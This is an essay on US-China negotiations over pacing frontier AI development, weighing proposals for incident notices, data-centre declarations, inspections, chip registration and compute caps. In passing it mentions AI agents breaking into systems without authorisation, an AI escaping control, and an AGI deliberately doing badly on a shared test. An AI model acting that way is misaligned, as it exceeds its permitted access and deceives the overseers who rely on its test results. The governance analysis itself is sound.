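In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but doesn't define how pacing would work. The signatories are mainly concerned that AI that designs its own successors could improve faster than people can understand or control it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

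On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators are a sensible place to start because a company can admit them without waiting for anyone else. But Beijing has little reason to trust evaluators invited by an American company, so a treaty would have to give the same access to Chinese inspectors or to equipment that China trusts.

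In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. He agreed to guardrails during the same visit, so it is unclear what he would accept. Some politicians want much stricter limits, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

Bessent gave a reason for refusing in early September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress optimistically suggests that Chinese cooperation could therefore change the American position. That depends on which payoff table from the start of the report applies. If exploiting a restrained rival is worth 5 points and mutual restraint 3, the United States does better by racing even if China pauses, and Bessent's reason isn't the real obstacle. If exploitation is worth only 2, proof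 of a Chinese pause would be a good reason for the United States to pause too.

### Rival advice on the next step

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain modest. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and to reduce a few risks, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and faulty code in critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. Chip export controls, China's open-source models, and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

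They blame the failure of an earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, partly on who attended. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

An exchange like this can work despite deep distrust because neither side relies on the other's promises. But it can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each government would adopt only the precautions it wanted anyway. Few governments would give up the option of using an obedient AGI against a rival unless the rival did the same.

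The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, wanted the September talks to address the loss of human control over AI and ways to slow development. It proposed an emergency line, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on AI alignment and control, and a joint presidential statement. Its argument doesn't require the American and Chinese governments to trust each other, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, which gives the party its own reasons to want American companies to be careful.

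The September talks established the channel and set a date for further talks, but the AI passages in the two texts neither define the phrase nor promise to publish research. A definition would be difficult to write. The phrase comes from a Chinese state television post meant to separate security threats from mere technological competition, but an obedient AGI that gives its owner a decisive lead is both.

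The shared interest in controlling AI might also shrink as the research succeeds. If even one country publishes a technique that stops AI from escaping, everyone is safer from accidents. But the same technique could make an AGI more reliably obedient to a government planning an attack.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress. At home, a government-industry consortium would run hardware testbeds and prize competitions and build one fully verifiable data centre. IFP would also make pacing conditional on thresholds that governments set for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, governments would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing AI.

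IFP also recommends tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead. This makes its advice harder for China to accept, because Chinese engineers would be helping build a verification system while the United States tried to hold their industry back.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more pessimistic. VOA reports that he thinks the September result may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to freeze the contest. McGuire has also written that talks should aim for some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. These views are compatible, but they leave open how talks could get from the September result to those constraints.

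He is probably right about formal limits in the next few months. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". IFP's verification work still seems the best use of those months because it takes the longest, much of it needs no agreement with China, and engineers could discuss the results in the low-key meetings that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend.

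### From incident notices to caps

The two countries could begin with steps that cost little and reveal little. Many of the later ones are already in the MIRI draft.

| Step | What must be ready first | Who gains most | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Reporting duties at home, a shared threshold, staff at both ends | Victims, and states whose AI has malfunctioned | Victims discover incidents before a notice arrives |
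| Declarations of large data centres | Common definitions and protection for confidential figures | The side with weaker intelligence | Satellites show sites missing from the list |
| Pilot inspections | Test equipment and legal access to one site in each country | The side with more doubts about the equipment | The host keeps offering the same showpiece |
| Chip registration | Factory and sales records, and a way to identify each chip | The side that knows less about the other's chip-making | The number of unexplained chips grows |
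| Caps | A reliable register, working inspections, agreed penalties and review dates | The laggard if the cap stops the leader from pulling away, or the leader if it preserves the gap | A party blocks reviews or keeps asking for exemptions |

**Incident notices.** The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then need a shared threshold for notifying each other. He suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country could trigger a notice. Chan emphasises serious physical or economic harm, such as from a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

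Triolo's threshold would cover a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, while Chan's might not. It would also produce many more notices, so each country would need staff to separate urgent cases from routine ones.

A government won't announce an attack it ordered, but it might use the channel to falsely report one as a malfunction. Notices would therefore be more useful with evidence, such as a sealed record of the agent's instructions.

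The first declarations could list only data centres with more than 10,000 chips. The other side can probably find these anyway, so a state gives away little by declaring them. If one country lists 60 sites and its rival's satellites show 64 likely ones, the rival can ask about the four that weren't listed.

Governments would need the power to get accurate figures on chips and training runs from companies. The American government has shown that it can act quickly against an AI company. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models, and Anthropic withdrew the one it had released to the public in response. But that order used export controls, and requiring companies to report these figures regularly might need a new law.

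In pilot inspections, each country would open one data centre running harmless work. To test the inspection equipment, Chinese engineers could try to hide training runs in the American centre, and American engineers could do the same in the Chinese one. If the engineers hid 29 runs, inspectors with a true detection rate of 90 per cent would catch them all only about 5 per cent of the time. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the rate was higher than 90 per cent, at least against the tricks the engineers had tried.

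If the host had spent months preparing the pilot site, the results would be weak evidence about ordinary data centres. After a successful pilot, inspectors should choose the next site from the declared list.

**Chip registration.** Governments could start with a registration threshold much higher than the 16 chips in the MIRI draft and lower it as their records improved. Until then, a state could legally keep an unregistered cluster just below the threshold. Such a cluster could reach the draft's limit on training compute in about three days if the threshold were 10,000 H100s, and in nine to ten months if it were 100. Starting at 10,000 chips would give governments useful practice, but the register couldn't be used to enforce a cap as low as MIRI's.

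Delay also makes registration harder. The United States has sales records for the chips it exports, but these will cover less of China's stock as Chinese factories supply more of it. China has placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 as it tries to develop its own chips, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Tighter export controls may slow China down, but they also encourage this shift.

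On 16 November, the United States restricted Chinese customers' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. This may push some of their work from data centres where a foreign operator can see how many chips they use to ones where nobody outside China can.

The first cap on training compute could be set slightly above the largest existing training runs. It would not restrict companies at first, and inspectors could practise on real cases. The danger is that governments stop there and claim success. The cap would have to fall a long way to reach the MIRI ceiling. If either state had AGI by then, the cap would also have to cover the computing used to run it.

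### Will there be time?

Suppose notices take six months to set up, declarations another six, pilot inspections twelve, registration twelve, and negotiations over a cap six. These steps would take 42 months if done one after another. If they began in December 2026, the cap would start in June 2030.

IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. It also cites a simple model from the research organisation METR in which AI can do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. The cap would come too late if the first forecast is right, but in time if the second is. If the first four steps began together, the process would take 18 months and end in June 2028.

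That schedule assumes the verification equipment works. Harack and colleagues think that developing ways to check compliance with rules on data-centre computing would take about five years of serious effort, until the end of 2031. This research is therefore the main source of delay, and starting it now would save more time than speeding up negotiations.

Governments may not want limits until something frightens them. Incidents drove much of the diplomacy of 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of US-China talks to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July added to the pressure. These events led the two governments to talk, but they haven't agreed on any limits.

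A larger crisis might move governments from talks to binding limits, depending on its cause. If an AI escaped everyone's control and damaged both countries, their governments would face a common threat. If one government ordered its AGI to attack the other, the victim would be more likely to retaliate than to negotiate. And if developers get better at making AI obedient, accidents should become rarer. Leaders might then conclude that the danger has passed just as their ability to order a decisive attack is growing. Waiting for a crisis before limiting obedient AGI is therefore especially risky.

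A crisis is also useful only to governments that have prepared for it. If public alarm lasts six months and the inspection equipment needs another eighteen months of testing, the equipment will be ready a year too late. IFP warns that unprepared governments might turn to crude measures such as banning AI data centres. But a temporary shutdown, checked with power meters, might be the only limit that either side could trust at such short notice.

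The two governments could instead agree now on limits that take effect later. Each may accept them more readily while it is unsure who will be ahead, since a state that knows it is about to win has little reason to sign. Choosing what triggers the limits is difficult, because a company can understate how much of its research is done by AI, and a government can order its AGI to do badly on a shared test. A successful AI attack on a power grid would be hard to miss, but limits that took effect only then might come too late.

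The limits could begin on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2028, unless both governments agreed to postpone them. Neither government could hide or fake the date's arrival. The date might prove too early or too late, though, and a government that expected to win could still withdraw before then.
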